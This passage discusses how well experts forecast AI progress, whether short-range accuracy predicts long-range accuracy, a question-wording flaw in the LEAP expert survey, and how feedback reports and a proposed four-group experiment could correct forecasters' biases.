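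Experts may not revise their dates even when they should. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion during the 2022 tournament barely changed either the specialists' or the superforecasters' forecasts, although both groups had incentives to share their best arguments. *The Naive Extrapolation Hypothesis and the Rosy-Gloomy Forecasts* (2014) found that financial analysts' long-term forecasts for a company also hardly changed after surprising quarterly results. This may be sensible, since one quarter can reveal little about a company's distant future. Experts might be persuaded more by their own errors than by other people's arguments, but neither study tested that.

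### Does short-range accuracy predict long-range accuracy?

The most direct evidence comes from political forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, small groups of forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the forecasts after all the deadlines had passed.

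Specialists in nuclear weapons forecast their subject better than the other participants, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057, but specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else (0.097 compared with 0.092). As forecasts reached further into the future, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones. This is mildly encouraging, because expertise helped at short range on the subject that stayed more predictable at long range.

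However, the forecasts covered only two topics, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. AI is changing quickly, so the result may not carry over.

The study offers less support for using the size of short-range errors to correct long-range forecasts. Forecasters gave border changes too low a probability at all three time horizons, but this bias was statistically significant only at five years. The study had too few forecasters and too many related outcomes to show whether the longer forecasts had the same bias, estimated less precisely, or a different one.

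The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Within | Specialists in nuclear weapons | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists scored better. Their forecasts for 50 and 100 years were almost the same as everyone else's, though, so someone who trusted them because of their record would have had no reason to adopt a different long-range figure. It would also have been a mistake to assume that the specialists were less worried about every period. Their averages imply about a 20% chance of nuclear use in the second 25 years if there was none in the first, compared with about 15% for the others.

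Forecasters can also learn a correct lesson about one time period and apply it wrongly to others. If an event has the same chance of happening in every five-year period, someone who gives it a 10% chance within five years should give it 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, within 25. Most people in the study who gave at least 10% for five years gave less than this formula implies for the longer periods. Suppose feedback persuades an AI expert to raise her five-year probability from 10% to 20%. By the same formula, her 25-year probability should rise from 41% to 67%, but she might add only ten points to it. The chance of reaching human-level AI needn't be constant over time, so the formula is only a check, but an expert who departs from it should be able to explain why.

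In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks, including those from AI. Accurate short-range forecasters may still turn out to be better at long-range forecasting, since nobody knows yet whose long-range forecasts were right. But for now, we can't use short-range accuracy to decide whose view of long-term risk to adopt. When the 2030 questions resolve, the institute will be able to check whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight.

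Forecasting skill seems to last from year to year. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compared the best and worst 500 forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and found that the gap between them persisted. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers ranked people by their average score over the same years. Persistent skill on short-range questions over several years also doesn't show that a forecaster would be accurate on a question that takes 20 years to resolve.

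Technology forecasts tend to be less accurate the further ahead they look. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study by Fye and colleagues in which 38–39% of forecasts succeeded at distances of up to ten years, but only 14% succeeded beyond that. A good record at five years may therefore be some evidence of accuracy at ten years, but very little at twenty. Fye's figures come from different forecasts at each distance, so they don't show whether the people who forecast best at short distances also did so at long ones.

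Bias also varies with the subject. The same tournament participants who underestimated AI overestimated climate technology. The experts' median forecast for carbon capture from the air in 2024 was 0.6 million tonnes, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) checked 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked between 2001 and 2005 after consulting experts. Excluding seven that were too vague, 21 of the remaining 33 had annual sales below $1 billion, mostly measured in 2015, and only four had sales above $10 billion. The magazine also missed smartphones and cloud computing. So an expert who learns that she underestimates how well AI will do in tests shouldn't assume that she also underestimates how much people will use it.

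### How a question can spoil its own feedback

Feedback depends on knowing what the expert was asked and what counts as a right answer. Both were unclear for one question in the first survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and estimated what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

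*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticised the question in November 2025, and the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then showed that the survey and the report had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
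- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. In an example of titotal's, she believes that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice with a probability of 90% if progress really is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Her answer to the second question is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Now suppose she expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. Weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, the average share she expects is 35%. That is her best answer to the third question because the institute scored it by squared error. Under absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, even with the same belief about AI.

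The table shows the feedback she would get in 2030, and the feedback for a colleague who had the same beliefs but mistook the question for one about probability and answered 23%.

| Answer | Error if 85% choose "rapid" | Error if 20% choose "rapid" |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (understood the question) | −50 points | +15 points |
| 23% (misread the question) | −62 points | +3 points |

If progress isn't rapid, the expert who misread the question will look like the better forecaster. At least one superforecaster on the panel has admitted misreading it, and titotal suspects that many others did too. No feedback report could show whether a forecaster had misjudged AI, misjudged their colleagues, or misread the question.

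The institute corrected its report. It had worded the question around the panel's votes because votes can be counted, while people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. titotal accepts that some questions need an answer researchers can score, and suggests first asking directly for the probability of each scenario and then asking separately about the panel's votes.

The votes may be hard to interpret even then. In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours. The original critic thought this was far too ambitious for the slowest option, while one of the report's authors replied that some people thought AI had already reached it. If people disagree this much about the present, their votes in 2030 will partly reflect how they read the scenarios.

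Feedback works better when experts forecast a number that will be published by a fixed date, such as the longest time horizon that METR reports by December 31. The forecasting question should also name the version of the test, because METR changed its estimates for existing models when it expanded its set of tasks.

### What should a feedback report contain?

A useful feedback report would list each forecast beside its outcome, for only the questions whose deadlines have passed, and give the expert's average signed error for each type of question. It should also say whether the expert expected too much or too little progress, because the sign alone doesn't show this. The tournament's experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their error was negative because they expected too much progress. Their errors on AI benchmarks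 were also negative, but there they had expected too little.

The report should also state how many independent outcomes the record is worth, since this determines how much of the average error to correct. If experts' true biases on a type of question scatter around zero with a standard deviation of b, and SE is the standard error of the expert's average error, the best fraction to correct is

b² / (b² + SE²)

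Suppose her 12 benchmark forecasts were 10 points too low on average, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 12 points and a correlation of 0.3. The 12 forecasts then provide as much information as 2.8 independent ones, and the standard error of her average error is 7.2 points. If b is 7 points, she should correct about half of her average error and raise her next forecasts by 5 points. If she treated the 12 errors as independent, she would raise them by 8 points using the same formula.

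She can't work out the standard error from her own results for one year, because a surprise that pushes all 12 errors in the same direction doesn't increase the scatter among them. In this example the errors would typically scatter by about 10 points, so the usual calculation would give a standard error of 2.9, less than half the true figure. The organisers need to estimate the correlation from several years of forecasts. Until they can, they should assume a figure and state it in the report.

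The main part of her report might look like this. The second row uses the same formula with smaller errors.

| Type of question | Outcomes known | Worth about | Average error | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score in one year | 12 | 2.8 independent outcomes | −10 points (expected too little progress) | Raise by 5 points |
| Share of companies using AI in one year | 8 | 2.6 independent outcomes | +4 points (expected too much progress) | Lower by 2 points |
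| Year of human-level AI | 0 | 0 | Unknown | None |

The last row belongs in the report because an expert who has just read the first row may want to move her date for human-level AI as well. She may have good reasons to, but she would have to explain why her benchmark error applies to that date. The report should warn her against correcting any error in full, and against correcting for an error again if she has already changed her method.

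Showing experts how a simple trend did on the same questions would also help. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. An expert who missed by 10 points when the trend missed by 12 has less to correct than one who missed by 10 when the trend missed by 3.

### An experiment with four groups

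*Forecasting AI Progress* also asked its experts to rate the importance of forecasting methods. Combining statistics with judgment got the highest average rating, 4.52 out of 5, and calibration training got the lowest, 2.79. Only six or seven people rated each method, and their ratings are opinions that an experiment could test.

All the experts would first answer about 20 one-year forecasting questions of several types without help, and give a date for human-level AI. Once the outcomes were known, the organisers would randomly assign the experts to see trend forecasts, a feedback report, both or neither before they answered a new set of questions. Those who saw neither would spend as long on background reading, so that extra attention to the task couldn't explain the results. They would still follow AI news, so the experiment would measure what a feedback report adds to what experts learn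 anyway.

With 320 experts, there would be 80 in each group. To test feedback, the organisers could compare all 160 people who received it with the 160 who didn't, and they could test trends in the same way. They would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations from either remedy. To have the same chance of detecting whether the two remedies strengthen or weaken each other, that effect would have to be about twice as large.

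Showing experts a trend and giving them feedback on past errors can correct the same error twice. Suppose an expert's benchmark forecasts are 10 points too low, and seeing a trend moves them up by 8. Her feedback report is based on earlier forecasts she made without the trend, and it recommends adding 5 points. If she does both, her forecasts end up 3 points too high, whereas the trend alone would have left them 2 points too low. The experts should therefore stay in the same groups for several years, so that later reports are based on forecasts made with the help they are still getting.

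Running the study for several years would also keep one unusually fast or slow year from skewing the result. Including questions on which experts had erred in the opposite direction would help, because raising every forecast would then make some forecasts worse. The organisers should report bias and scatter separately, and check whether people's ranges contain the outcome more often.

Researchers could test automatic methods without collecting new forecasts. They would take the forecasts of the experts who had no help, correct them by formula or average them with the trend, and score the results. If the adjusted forecasts were as accurate as those of people who received the reports, there would be little reason to write reports to improve accuracy.

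The experts' dates for human-level AI would remain unscored, but the organisers could see whether feedback changed those dates and ask the experts why. *Forecasting AI Progress* recommends studies lasting five to ten years and suggests checking whether forecasters who are well calibrated at short range are also well calibrated at long range. If the first round included some five- and ten-year questions about AI, the organisers could eventually see whether the experts who learned most from their one-year errors had also improved their longer forecasts.
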